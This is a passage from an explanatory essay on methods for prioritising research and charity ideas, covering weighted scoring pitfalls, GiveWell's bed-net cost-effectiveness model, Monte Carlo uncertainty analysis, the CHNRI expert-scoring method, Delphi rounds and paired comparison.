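More seriously, multiplying removes the limit that adding places on the influence of any one estimate. If the estimate of A's benefit is more than 2.5 times too high, B is the better idea, and the sum picked it for the wrong reason. The limit protects the researcher if a large number is a mistake, but causes them to reject the best idea if the number is correct. Adding therefore makes more sense early on, when the largest differences are likely to be errors, and for criteria that have no natural unit. Once researchers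 can estimate benefit, probability and cost with some confidence, they should multiply them and not include the result in a sum of ratings.

The method of combining scores matters less when the options are similar. Tofallis multiplied the raw figures for 83 business schools and got ranks that differed from the guide's by less than one place on average. Ideas for research or new charities can differ a hundredfold, so the method probably affects their ranks more.

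### Double counting

Two columns may measure the same thing under different names. Suppose a researcher adds "ease of execution" to the table but scores it by judging the chance of success again, so that A gets another 2 and B another 8. B's lead in the sum grows from 1.5 to 7.5. Multiplying the scores no longer ranks A first either, because the products become 200 for A and 320 for B.

A researcher using Charity Entrepreneurship's criteria can count the same information more than once. Weak evidence, for example, can lower an idea's score for evidence, its chance of success and the cost-effectiveness estimates that the researcher collects from others. Charity Entrepreneurship also lists this problem among the weaknesses of informed consideration, since the researcher's overall impression comes partly from facts already in the table.

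The usual remedy is to remove or merge overlapping columns. Keeney and Raiffa list non-redundancy as a property of a good set of criteria. Grouping related questions under one heading with one weight also helps, because a researcher can then ask ten questions about evidence without giving evidence ten times the influence. Charity Entrepreneurship tells researchers not to build their own cost-effectiveness model inside the weighted factor model, which keeps the cost-effectiveness estimate from counting twice in the verdict.

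Scores in two columns can be correlated without any double counting. For example, programmes that improve health may also tend to raise incomes, and a funder who values both should count both. The second column double counts if a higher score in it would earn an idea no extra credit when its score in the first stayed the same.

### Rank reversal

The method used to rescale scores can also change a ranking, even if the original scores and weights stay the same. Tofallis gives an example with two applicants, one scoring 9 and 3 on two criteria and the other 1 and 8, with weights of 40% and 60%. Dividing each score by the highest score on that criterion puts the second applicant ahead, by 0.644 to 0.625. Dividing by the total of the scores on that criterion instead puts the first ahead, by 0.524 to 0.476.

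This happens because the same weights mean different things on the two scales. One unit of the second criterion is worth about 1.7 units of the first criterion on the first scale, but only 1.36 on the other. A funder who agreed to weights of 40% and 60% could not tell which exchange rate they had accepted. Decision analysts therefore ask for the exchange rate and calculate the weights from it.

Removing an option can have the same effect. In another of Tofallis's examples, five applicants are scored on four equally weighted criteria, and the researcher divides each score by the highest score on that criterion before adding them up. Applicants S and T then drop out because each did very badly on one criterion.

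| Applicant | Scores on the four criteria | Total among five | Total among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 7, 180, 100 | 3.00 | 3.28 |
| Q | 3, 8, 140, 98 | 2.98 | 3.36 |
| R | 5, 5, 155, 100 | 2.97 | 3.49 |
| S | 1, 9, 155, 95 | 2.92 | – |
| T | 9, 1, 160, 90 | 2.90 | – |

Removing T reverses the order of the remaining three. T had the highest score on the first criterion, so without it the highest score falls from 9 to 5, and each point on that criterion is worth almost twice as much. R gains the most because it has the most points on that criterion of the three.

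This can happen to anyone who cuts a long list in stages, since each cut changes the list. Z-scores carry the same risk because the mean and standard deviation depend on which ideas remain. The simplest protection is to fix the ends of every scale before scoring and keep them after each cut, so that an idea's score doesn't depend on which other ideas are on the list. Multiplying the scores also avoids both reversals above, because dividing a whole column by any number changes every product by the same factor.

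### False precision

A total score of 7.43 looks like a measurement even when it comes from guesses. Charity Entrepreneurship admits that scoring non-numerical evidence can make the result seem more objective than it is. It also admits that readers often look closely only at the final figures, which makes it hard to trace the many questions behind them.

A deliberately silly example in AIM's training guide shows how little a small lead can mean. AIM ranks three novels for a holiday by quality (30% of the score), appetite for reading the book now (40%), reading time (15%) and physical weight (15%). *White Teeth* comes first with 0.09 and *Foe* second with 0.04. Their quality scores are reader ratings of 3.79 and 3.72 out of 5, but after conversion to z-scores this gap gives *White Teeth* a 0.44-point advantage. *Foe*'s full-point lead on appetite gives it an advantage of only 0.40 points.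 Moving three percentage points of weight from quality to appetite puts *Foe* first.

A researcher can check for this by varying the weights and seeing when the order changes. *Weight stability intervals for multi-criteria decision analysis* (2026) is about methods for finding how far a weight can move without changing the ranking. In the earlier example, if chance and cost share the remaining weight equally, B has the higher sum only while benefit has less than about 37% of the weight. Equal weights give benefit 33%, so a small increase would remove B's lead. This check only covers errors in the weights. A ranking that stays the same under every reasonable set of weights may still rest on bad scores, or on adding scores that the researcher should have multiplied.

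People who cannot say whether evidence deserves a weight of 30% or 35% can rank the criteria by importance instead. *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* (Danielson) surveys ways to derive weights from such limited information. One standard method averages all the sets of weights that fit the ranking, which gives 61%, 28% and 11% for three criteria. Nobody has to invent a precise preference, but the resulting weights are no more accurate than the ranking.

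Evaluators can also leave out the total score. AIM recommends a plain table with written descriptions when there are about 15 options rather than 100, when the decision is important and the table is the only tool, or when a single number would hide valuable information. For its own final choice of charity ideas, AIM uses a table that lists the cost-effectiveness result, a judgement of how speculative that result is, the quality of the evidence, expert views, limiting factors and remaining uncertainties. Its decision-makers can then recommend an idea that does much better on some criteria than on others, if they think its strengths outweigh its weaknesses.

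## Estimating cost-effectiveness with explicit models

The cost-effectiveness result in AIM's final table comes from an explicit model. The first reason Charity Entrepreneurship gives for building models is that they try to estimate directly how much good a dollar does, while ratings out of ten give only an indirect indication.

Models also preserve differences of scale. If one charity could grow a thousand times as large as another, a model multiplies its benefits by a thousand, whereas someone rating both out of ten might give them a 9 and a 5. A modeller also has to put a number on every step. Most people, including experts, treat whether a government will adopt a policy as a yes-or-no question, but a 20% chance and an 80% chance give estimates that differ fourfold.

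Once the numbers are written down, anyone can change one and see how much it affects the result. Two people who disagree about a programme can find out whether they disagree about its cost, the evidence for it or the value of saving a life.

### A model of mosquito nets

GiveWell used a model of this kind in August 2025, when it recommended giving $9.6 million to a charity that buys insecticide-treated mosquito nets, the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF). The money was for delivering 4.4 million nets in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). GiveWell (2026) describes the main steps of the model behind the grant. The first few steps estimate how many young children's deaths the money will prevent.

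| Input | Best guess | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $24 | 400,000 children |
| Share who would have slept under a net anyway | 24% | 300,000 additional children |
| Years of protection from a net | 1.5 | 450,000 child-years |
| Yearly death rate from malaria | 1.1% | 5,000 deaths without the nets |
| Reduction in those deaths | 50% | 2,500 deaths averted |

That comes to about $3,800 per death averted. The $24 includes the price of the nets. GiveWell had already bought them with an earlier grant, so the model attributes only part of the campaign's benefit to the delivery grant.

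Most of these inputs come from smaller calculations. For a later grant covering the whole country, GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) averages three estimates of the share of children who die before age five (6.8%, 9.0% and 9.3%) to get 8.4%. It attributes 35.5% of those deaths directly to malaria and adds 0.569 indirect deaths for each direct one, which brings malaria's share to 56%. GiveWell thinks that share could be off by 30% in either direction. A study of tissue samples from children who died in Sierra Leone, where malaria is similarly common, found that malaria contributed to 43% of the deaths.

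To estimate the effect of nets, GiveWell starts with trial results. Its *Against Malaria Foundation*, which covers an earlier set of net grants, estimates that malaria deaths among young children would fall by 68% if all these children had effective nets. GiveWell uses lower figures for real campaigns, partly because some mosquitoes resist the insecticide.

GiveWell also discounts trial results for programmes with weaker evidence. One trial found that treating children for intestinal worms raised their adult incomes by 10% a year. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) counts only 13% of that effect, because nobody has replicated it and the treatment's effect on schooling was too small to explain such a large gain. Trials of vitamin A supplements found 19% fewer child deaths on average, but GiveWell now expects a reduction of 1% to 11%, depending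 on location. It still estimates that its most recent vitamin A grant is 25 times as cost-effective as the benchmark.

Next, the model converts deaths averted into units of value. GiveWell starts from its weight of 100 for a death averted and adjusts it for age, using a 2020 survey of about 70 of its largest donors. According to GiveWell (2025), the weight is 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old and 12 for someone over 80. For malaria deaths under the age of five, the weight averages 116. At $3,800 per death averted, a unit of value in Ituri costs about $33, compared with roughly $300 at the benchmark, so the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness starts at nine times the benchmark.

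The remaining steps multiply this figure:

9 ÷ 0.63 × 1.53 × 0.75 × 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 16

Averting young children's deaths makes up 63% of the main benefits, so dividing by 0.63 adds the rest, which are deaths averted at older ages (17%) and higher incomes later in life (21%). GiveWell then adds 53% for smaller benefits and drawbacks, and subtracts 25% for considerations specific to the charity. The last two factors in the calculation reflect how the grant changes other funders' spending. The result is 16x the benchmark, equivalent to $3,700 per life saved.

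The final 4% reduction accounts for "funging", GiveWell's term for the risk that its money replaces money another funder would have given. An earlier version of the model used about 15%. GiveWell lowered the figure after the United States cut foreign aid, because the other likely funders could hardly keep their existing commitments.

Other funders' reactions can matter much more than this. In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets across the DRC. The grant will buy 92 million nets, or $3 per net, but GiveWell estimates that it will lead to only 46 million additional nets, or $6 per additional net. This is because the Global Fund, an international health funder, would otherwise have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets itself, and can now spend that money on delivery alone.

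The Ituri grant also shows how a model can help people find the source of a disagreement. An outside organisation had modelled every province in the DRC and concluded that Ituri should have low priority for nets. GiveWell traced this low ranking mainly to survey data that put Ituri in the bottom fifth of provinces for net use. The surveyors had probably visited just before or during a net campaign, when many households had worn-out nets or none. AMF's follow-up of an earlier campaign found that net use after 18 months was 72% in Ituri and 77% nationally. GiveWell kept most of its estimate but cut expected net use by 15%, to 62%.

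Disagreements about values are harder to settle with data. If a young child's death counted for half as much, the Ituri result would fall from 16x to about 11x. The research organisation IDinsight ran the 2019 survey of people living in poverty. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that many respondents would not trade a life for any number of cash transfers. IDinsight began a new series of studies for GiveWell in 2025.

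### Ranges and simulations

A single best guess gives no idea of how wrong it might be. GiveWell therefore gives many inputs a range that it thinks has a 50% chance of containing the true value, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The simplest sensitivity analysis moves one input across its range while holding the others fixed. For Ituri, this gives:

| Input | Range | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
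| Yearly death rate from malaria | 0.44% to 1.8% | 6x to 25x |
| Years of protection | 1.0 to 1.9 | 11x to 21x |
| Adjustment for the charity | −50% to 0% | 11x to 21x |
| Cost per child reached | $30 to $18 | 13x to 21x |
| Reduction in malaria deaths | 40% to 60% | 13x to 19x |
| Share with a net anyway | 32% to 15% | 14x to 18x |
| Smaller benefits and drawbacks | 42% to 63% | 15x to 17x |
| Funging | −6% to −1% | 15x to 16x |

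The death rate is the only input whose range includes values that would take the programme below 8x, GiveWell's threshold at the time. The ranges are judgements, because many inputs have no statistical margin of error. Even where a trial reports one, it does not cover doubts about the trial's design.

Monte Carlo simulation shows the combined effect of uncertainty in several inputs. The modeller gives each input a probability distribution, and a computer draws one value from each and calculates the result. It repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of results. For the $276 million grant, GiveWell's best guess is also 16x, and the middle half of the distribution runs from 5.4x to 20.8x, so at least a quarter of it lies below the current threshold of 6x. GiveWell made the grant anyway because it thinks the programme would exceed the threshold in most plausible cases.

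The spread also limits how finely a funder can rank programmes. GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium* (2026) estimates the cost-effectiveness of net campaigns in different places at 9x to 23x. Each figure is so uncertain that a gap between 16x and 19x means little. GiveWell designs its estimates mainly to tell whether a programme clears the threshold, not to rank the programmes above it.

A modeller can also work out how much each input contributes to the overall spread. If the inputs in the Ituri table are independent and roughly lognormal (their logarithms follow a normal distribution), the death rate accounts for nearly 60% of the variance in the logarithm of the result, and the cost per child for about 8%. A researcher with limited time would usually learn more from studying malaria deaths than from checking the budget. This is an informal use of the value of information, the expected gain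 from learning something before making a decision.

Several tools make such simulations easier. Guesstimate is a spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges instead of single numbers. For its 20-hour models, Charity Entrepreneurship first builds a normal spreadsheet and then rebuilds it in Guesstimate, partly because the same mistake is less likely to end up in both. Squiggle is a small programming language for estimates. Users can write "18 to 30" for an uncertain cost, and the software treats this as the middle 90% of a lognormal distribution. GiveWell has kept its models in ordinary spreadsheets so that donors and outside experts can read them.

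Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, proposed that it rank programmes by a low point in each one's cost-effectiveness distribution, such as the 20th percentile, to guard against the optimizer's curse. GiveWell declined because it already discounts uncertain inputs (an informal kind of shrinkage), so a second penalty would make programmes like deworming look less cost-effective than it believes they are.

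### Averages of ratios

Cost-effectiveness is a ratio, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Suppose a vaccination drive will gain 100 QALYs and has an equal chance of costing $10,000 or $40,000. It gains 10 QALYs per $1,000 at the lower cost and 2.5 at the higher cost, an average of 6.25. But its average cost is $25,000, which gives only 4 QALYs per $1,000. A funder who requires 5 QALYs per $1,000 would accept the drive based on the first figure but reject it based on the second.

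The right figure depends on what the funder commits to. A funder who agrees to pay for the whole drive, whatever it costs, will spend $25,000 on average and should use 4 QALYs per $1,000. A funder who gives a fixed $10,000 to a drive that can grow or shrink will gain either 100 or 25 QALYs, an average of 62.5, and should use 6.25 QALYs per $1,000. The Ituri table shows a smaller version of the same effect. The ends of the cost range give 21x and 13x, which average 17x, while the midpoint cost of $24 gives 16x.

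Averaging the cost per QALY is worse, because if there is any chance that the drive achieves nothing, the cost per QALY in that case is infinite, and so is the average. Modellers who simulate a fixed budget avoid this by averaging the good done per dollar.

Multiplication is easier to handle. If two inputs are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, so a simulation and a plain spreadsheet give the same expected value. But the inputs must be averages rather than most likely values, which can be far below the average when a quantity is usually small but occasionally enormous.

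### Comparing causes in one model

GiveWell compares health programmes, and Animal Charity Evaluators compares animal charities, but few organisations compare across these causes. *Introducing Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Prioritization Series* criticises how often people choose between causes by intuition. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities released a model that compares global health, animal welfare and reducing the risk of human extinction on one scale, DALYs averted (or their equivalent) per $1,000. A separate part of the model estimates the value of research that might lead funders to better programmes.

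For global health, the model takes estimates from GiveWell and others and puts ranges around them. For animals, it multiplies the number affected by the improvement in their lives, then discounts the result based on the chance that the species is sentient and how much welfare it can experience. For extinction, it counts the years of human life that a project adds or destroys. Users can replace any of the ranges with their own.

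The model draws 150,000 samples of each input. If a project has a 30% chance of failing, it achieves nothing in about 30% of the simulated futures, whereas a simpler model would cut its value by 30% in all of them. The average is the same, but the simulation also records how often the money is wasted or does harm.

With inputs that Rethink Priorities finds plausible, the best animal welfare programmes have a much higher expected value than the best global health programmes. Work to prevent extinction has a higher expected value than either if the model counts the distant future, mostly because of guesses about how long humanity will survive and how fast it will spread through space. This estimated average is so unstable that it can change from positive to negative between runs, and it stabilises only after billions of samples. If an average depends on an outcome with a probability of one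 in a million, 150,000 samples have only a 14% chance of including that outcome.

Attitudes to risk matter with this kind of distribution. In the invented example below, ranking the options by expected value gives the same order as in Rethink Priorities' results, but two other ways of judging them change that order.

| Option, per $1,000 | DALYs averted | Expected value | Ignoring chances below 1 in 1,000 | Average of the worse half |
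|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 20 for certain | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Campaign for hens | 50% chance of 200, otherwise 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Preventing extinction | 1 in 10,000 chance of +10 million, 1 in 20,000 chance of −10 million, otherwise 0 | 500 | 0 | −1,000 |

A donor who maximises expected value picks work to prevent extinction, one who ignores tiny chances picks hen welfare, and one who looks at the worse half of each option's outcomes picks bed nets. The last two care about whether their own gift does good. A donor who most wants the world to avoid a catastrophe could value extinction work above its expected value, because the work makes extinction less likely on balance. Risk aversion can therefore move a cause up or down the ranking.

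Rethink Priorities has built a newer model, which it uses to allocate money from a fund it launched in May 2026. According to its announcement, the model covers moral weights, discounting of future benefits, attitudes to risk, uncertainty about AI and ways of combining ethical views. It compares charitable funds by the marginal cost-effectiveness of the programmes they support. Donors can take a quiz on their own views to get a personal allocation. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund Our First Distribution Round* describes the model and the range of funds it covers as works in progress.

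### Omissions, correlations and mistakes

A simulation covers only the uncertainty that the modeller puts into it. If the model leaves out something important, running it more times makes the result look more precise without correcting the error. The 2023 cross-cause model, for example, could not represent campaigns for vegetarianism or work on how institutions make decisions. With its $276 million grant, GiveWell provides about two-thirds of the money for nets in the DRC from 2027 to 2029. GiveWell lists beside its estimate the risk that other funders might respond by giving less to malaria in later years.

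The modeller can reply that leaving out a factor amounts to assuming it has no effect, which may be worse than a rough guess. An omission also changes a ranking only if it affects some options more than others. Leaving out a side effect shared by every net campaign does little harm when comparing provinces, but it could matter a great deal when comparing nets with research. GiveWell acknowledges that adjusting inputs or running a simulation cannot make up for a model that has the wrong inputs. It therefore also considers factors outside the model, such as whether experts it trusts support a programme and whether the charity has a good record.

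Treating correlated inputs as independent causes a different error. Take two inputs that are each equally likely to be 1 or 3. If they are independent, their product averages 4. If they are always equal, it averages 5, and if one is high whenever the other is low, it is always 3. The 2023 cross-cause model mostly drew its inputs independently. Rethink Priorities warned that the expected value of projects to prevent extinction might be hugely negative if they are more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads quickly through space. A modeller can link inputs that share a cause, as Rethink Priorities did in some places, but only after suspecting that they are related.

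Ordinary mistakes can be just as large. GiveWell found five errors in DCP2's figure for deworming, which together helped make it about a hundred times too favourable. GiveWell also found bad inputs in its own models. To account for insecticide resistance, it had reduced the estimated effect of nets by 59% in Chad but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria, based on very noisy tests. Another calculation implied that rotavirus caused 2% of young children's diarrhoea deaths in the Indian state of Bihar and 36% in the Nigerian state of Bauchi. If so, the rotavirus vaccine would prevent almost none of these deaths in Bihar, yet it cut severe stomach infections by 54% in an Indian trial.

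Because the models are explicit, other people can find errors like these and test some of the predictions. GiveWell used a 2023–24 household survey to compare children born in the DRC before and after net campaigns. Its *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that mortality was 16% lower among children born in the year after a campaign, while GiveWell's model implied a fall of at most about 14%. The agreement is encouraging, but the margin of error for that year includes no effect. The evidence is stronger when GiveWell combines all the groups born after a campaign (p = 0.021). *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* says that an independent researcher has tried to replicate the analysis and that GiveWell is reviewing the results.

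Charity Entrepreneurship planned to give its models more than 20% but probably no more than 33% of the weight in its final verdicts. By that stage it has removed the ideas that look least cost-effective, so the remaining ideas differ less and more of the difference between their estimates is due to error. A researcher who likes an idea may also choose favourable inputs without noticing. Charity Entrepreneurship expects models to be most useful where ideas could differ by very large factors and its other methods are less reliable.

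## Ranking by panels of experts and by paired comparison

An explicit model needs inputs, and for many research ideas nobody has measured them. A funder can't measure how likely a study of infant growth is to change the way clinics treat babies, but it can ask people who know the field and combine their answers.

One argument for averaging experts' scores is that independent errors partly cancel. If 25 experts rate an idea out of 100, each with a typical error of 10 points, the typical error of their average is 10 ÷ √25, or 2 points. Rudan describes an experiment that tested this on questions with known numerical answers. About 200 people with the same expertise answered ten questions from their own field, ten on general knowledge and ten from an unrelated specialism. Their average was close to the truth in their own field, less accurate on general knowledge and entirely inaccurate in the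 unrelated field. The average improved when people who felt unsure could decline to answer. So pooling helps only where individuals already know something, and even specialists may know little about the value of a study that nobody has done yet.

Specialists usually know what is feasible because they have watched earlier projects fail. According to Charity Entrepreneurship, well-placed experts often have information a year before it becomes public. Experts also rarely change their minds because of a mistyped number that would ruin a cost-effectiveness model.

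People may also accept a ranking more readily if they helped to make it. A researcher whose favourite idea ranks 40th has less reason to object if 50 colleagues scored the list with equal votes. Parisa Mansoori's exercise, *Setting research priorities to achieve long-term health targets in Iran*, involved funders and policymakers early for this reason.

### The CHNRI method

The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) developed the most widely used procedure of this kind in health research, and researchers have published more than 200 exercises based on it. Rudan, Gibson and colleagues (2008), in *Setting Priorities in Global Child Health Research Investments*, divide the work among three groups. Managers who represent the funders choose the criteria and define the population, the health problem, the time allowed and how much risk is acceptable. Technical experts list the research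 questions and score them. Other stakeholders, who may include patients and members of the public, can then give some criteria more weight than others.

The method has five standard criteria. The 2008 guidelines suggest three yes-or-no questions for each, such as these:

| Criterion | Example of what scorers judge |
|---|---|
| Answerability | Can researchers design a study that answers the question? |
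| Effectiveness | Would the resulting treatment or programme work? |
| Deliverability | Could the health system deliver and afford it? |
| Maximum potential to reduce disease | Could it remove at least 5% of the disease burden? 10%? 15%? |
| Effect on equity | Would underprivileged people be the most likely to benefit? |

Each expert works alone and answers yes (1 point), no (0) or undecided (0.5). Experts who don't know enough to judge leave a blank, which does not count. The score on each criterion is therefore:

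100 × (yes + ½ × undecided) ÷ (yes + undecided + no)

The research priority score is the average of the criterion scores.

In *A WHO global research priority agenda for wasting and nutritional oedema*, Daniel, Bendabenda and colleagues (2026) used the method to set priorities for research on severely undernourished young children. They collected research gaps from a 2023 World Health Organization guideline and asked 63 people to add to the list. Fifty people then scored the resulting 150 questions on four criteria, which left out the potential to reduce disease. Because people scored only the topics they knew, a typical question had about 33 usable answers.

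The top-ranked question asked how well smaller amounts of therapeutic food work for children with severe wasting (dangerously low weight for their height), compared with the standard amount. It scored 92.4 for answerability, which is the result if, for example, 29 people agree that a study is feasible, three are undecided and one disagrees, since (29 + 1.5) ÷ 33 = 92.4%. It also scored 93.9 for effectiveness, 97.0 for deliverability and 92.2 for equity. Its priority score was the average of these four scores, 93.9.

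Daniel and colleagues weighted the criteria equally. If stakeholders had given equity half of the total weight and split the rest equally, the food question would have scored 93.3. The third-ranked question, about how to define healthy growth in young infants, would have overtaken it with 93.7. In another study, Kerri Wazny and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to ask members of the public to weight 15 criteria.

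A score of 50 can mean that every expert is undecided, or that half say yes and half say no. CHNRI exercises therefore also report average expert agreement, the share of scorers who gave the most common answer, which is 100% in the first case and 50% in the second. It was 89.3% for the food question. This figure adds little near the top of a ranking, because an idea can score over 90 only if nearly everyone says yes.

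Peige Song and Yajie Zhu proposed a finer measure that uses all the answers. It is the exponential of the negative entropy, so it is lower when answers are more evenly spread. If 70% of experts say yes and 30% say no, it gives 54%. If 70% say yes, 15% are undecided and 15% say no, it gives 44%. The older measure gives 70% in both cases.

### What a priority score leaves out

A high CHNRI score is a poor substitute for an estimate of cost-effectiveness. The score mostly reflects how many experts are optimistic about an idea, and depends much less on how much good they expect from it. An expert who thinks a discovery could remove 15% of a disease gives the same answers as one who thinks it could remove 60%. The score may also leave out cost, which is an optional criterion, not one of the standard five.

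Averaging also has the problem that Tofallis described with added scores, because high scores on some criteria can make up for a very low score on another. With the five standard criteria, a question that no study could answer still scores 80 out of 100 if it gets full marks on the other four. Managers can prevent this by first excluding ideas that score below a minimum on a chosen criterion, an option that *Ideometrics* (2025) describes.

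The choice of criteria can favour safe, short-term work. Of the top 20 questions about undernourished children, 13 concerned how to deliver treatments and none aimed to discover new ones. This may reflect real needs, but scorers also had to judge whether researchers could answer each question by 2030. In a review of the first 50 CHNRI exercises, discovery research did better when the time horizon was 20 to 30 years or no effective treatment existed.

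Small gaps between scores mean little. The top 20 questions all scored between 90.0 and 93.9. The food question would have lost three points and fallen from first to 14th if one of the 33 or so scorers had disagreed on all four criteria instead of agreeing. The question ranked second has a published total of 93.6, but its published criterion scores average 94.05, which would put it first. One of those figures is presumably a misprint.

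Rudan (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, says the process gives funders information about each idea's strengths and weaknesses and leaves them to decide where to invest. In 2009, representatives of 16 funders rated the leading priorities from five CHNRI exercises on child deaths, and their views often differed from the researchers'.

There is some evidence that research follows these rankings. A CHNRI exercise identified 20 priorities for newborn health in 2014. A review found that by 2022 researchers had taken up eight of them to a high degree, 11 moderately and one very little. The review did not establish how much of this work would have happened without the ranking.

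### How many experts a stable ranking needs

Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, studied panel size using data from the same newborn exercise, in which 91 experts scored 205 ideas. They simulated 1,000 panels of each size, from 15 to 90 people, by drawing experts at random and allowing the same expert to be drawn more than once. They then compared each panel's top 20 ideas with the full group's.

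| Experts on the panel | Ideas shared with the full group's top 20 (median) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 12 |
| 50 | 14 |
| 55 | 15 |
| 90 | 16 |

Chance alone would give a panel's top 20 an overlap of about two ideas with the full group's. Across all 205 ideas, the correlation between a panel's ranking and the full group's reached 0.95 with 45 experts. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that 45 to 55 experts are enough for a highly reproducible result. They defined "stable" as an overlap of 15 out of 20, which they acknowledge is arbitrary, so a stable panel can still disagree with the full group about a quarter of the top 20. The exercise on undernourished children, with about 33 answers per question, fell short of even this standard.

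A stable ranking can still be wrong, and there is no list of correct answers to check it against. The ranking also depends on who is on the panel. The 53 experts based in rich countries and the 38 based in poorer ones shared only eight of their top 20 ideas. Some of that difference is chance, because small panels disagree anyway, but Yoshida and colleagues think the experts' location probably contributed. A funder who recruited 55 experts from rich countries alone could get a very stable list that experts elsewhere would not endorse.

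The experts in poorer countries also scored more generously, with a median total score of 72 against 57. This can affect the ranking because not everyone scores every idea and blanks do not count. An idea that only the generous group feels able to judge keeps its high marks, while the stricter group lowers the scores of the others.

### Delphi rounds

CHNRI scorers work without seeing one another's answers. In the Delphi method, experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The organiser can repeat this until the answers settle. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described the method in 1963.

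Suppose five experts put the chance that a vaccine trial will succeed at 10%, 15%, 20%, 20% and 70%. A simple average gives 27%, whatever the reason for the outlier. In a Delphi process, the expert who said 70% can explain that a similar, unpublished trial has just succeeded, and the others may raise their estimates. Alternatively, that expert may discover that they misread the question.

Revision can spread mistakes just as easily. If the other four move toward a confident colleague who is wrong, the panel will agree more but be less accurate. Rudan objects that participants with strong opinions, or the managers, can influence everyone else at each stage. He led the development of the rival method, and he describes Delphi as including group discussion, but organisers often keep answers anonymous to reduce this pressure. *Research priorities to reduce the impact of COVID-19* makes a similar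 case for private scoring, arguing that junior experts may feel obliged to echo senior ones and that people suggest bolder ideas when nobody can link them to a bad one.

The Delphi method is most useful when experts disagree because they have different information. If they have all read the same evidence and their errors are random, discussion adds little and an average of their private answers is safer. An organiser who is unsure which case applies can record everyone's private answers before the first exchange, then check whether people changed their answers because of new facts or just moved toward the majority.

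### Comparing ideas in pairs

Charity Entrepreneurship advises its researchers to ask comparative questions, which experts often answer very well. Yes-or-no answers cannot show that one idea is a thousand times better than another, and few experts can put a number on what a study is worth.

In paired comparison by ratios, an expert says how many times as valuable one idea is as another. If A is worth ten times B, and B is worth three times C, then A should be worth 30 times C. Giving C a value of 1 puts all three on one scale, with B at 3 and A at 30. The funder can then divide each idea's value by its cost. If A costs 20 times as much as B, B does twice as much good per dollar as A.

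Two comparisons are enough to place three ideas on the scale, and a third tests whether the expert's answers are consistent. If the first two answers imply that A is worth 30 times C, but the expert then compares A and C directly and says that A is worth only five times C, at least one of the three answers must be wrong. The expert can reconsider them, or the organiser can combine the conflicting ratios.

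The usual way to combine ratios is the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. If three routes through an expert's answers make an idea 60, 20 and 25 times as valuable as the reference, the combined figure is the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31. An ordinary average can give contradictory results. If one answer makes A worth ten times B and another makes it worth a tenth of B, the geometric mean makes them equal, but the ordinary average makes A worth about five times B, or B worth about five times A if the ratios are written as B to A.

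Nuño Sempere's *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (March 2022) tested paired comparison with six researchers in effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Each researcher spent one to two hours comparing 15 works, which ranged from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Comparing every pair would have taken 105 judgements, but the software used a sorting procedure that needs at most 45. This procedure also prevents anyone from ranking A above B, B above C and C above A.

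The researchers broadly agreed on the order of the works, apart from a few large disagreements. Their ratios were much less consistent. One researcher, Misha Yagudin, gave a chain of answers that implied one work was 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as another, but he put the ratio at 33 when he compared the two directly. Gavin Leech tried to be consistent and mostly succeeded, but for one pair of works his answers implied a ratio of either 10 or 50,000, depending on which comparisons were used.

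The researchers also disagreed about how much the works differed in value. The ratio between the best and worst works was about 130,000 for Fin Moorhouse (5.1 orders of magnitude) and about 4 trillion for Leech (12.6 orders of magnitude).

Agreement on the order is enough for a funder choosing between projects that cost the same, but if the better project costs 50 times as much, the choice depends on whether it is worth 10 times as much as the other or 1,000 times. The geometric mean also gives more influence to people who use extreme ratios. If one researcher says A is worth 10 times B and another says B is worth 10,000 times A, the geometric mean values B at about 32 times A. In a CHNRI exercise with 33 scorers, by contrast, one person can move an idea's score by at most about three points.

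Sempere had hoped to use the pooled values as a best guess against which forecasters could judge new projects. The results made him more sceptical, and he decided to improve the method before building on it. The test was weak because only six people took part, for an hour or two each, and he thinks they would have done better with more time. Some were also unsure whether "value" meant total or counterfactual value. He proposed borrowing from the Delphi method by having participants first revise their own answers to make them more consistent, and then discuss them with one another.

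### Shared bias and self-interest

Averaging does not remove errors that experts have in common. If each expert's typical error is *s* and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*, the typical error of the average of *n* experts is:

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

With *s* = 10 and *r* = 0.2, a panel of 25 has a typical error of 4.8 points, compared with 2 points if the errors were independent. A panel of 1,000 still has a typical error of 4.5. A funder in this position gains more from recruiting experts with different backgrounds than from adding more of the same kind.

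Experts in one field have usually read the same papers and trained in similar places. Charity Entrepreneurship warns that they may more readily dismiss ideas from outside their circle, and often judge new ideas more sceptically than projects they have already supported. Many also stand to gain from the ranking. For example, CHNRI scorers judge a list that includes their own suggestions, and a high rank may help them win grants.

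One self-interested scorer in a panel of 50 can shift an idea's score by at most two points. But if ten of the 50 work on the idea's topic and say yes wherever an impartial expert would be undecided, they raise its score by ten points, more than twice the gap between first and 20th place in the ranking of questions about undernourished children.

It can be hard to tell bias from better knowledge when people rate their own work. In Sempere's experiment, Linch Zhang rated one of his own forum posts as fairly valuable, while the other raters did not. He may have overrated it or known of benefits that they had not seen. He rated another of his own pieces lower than most of the other raters did.

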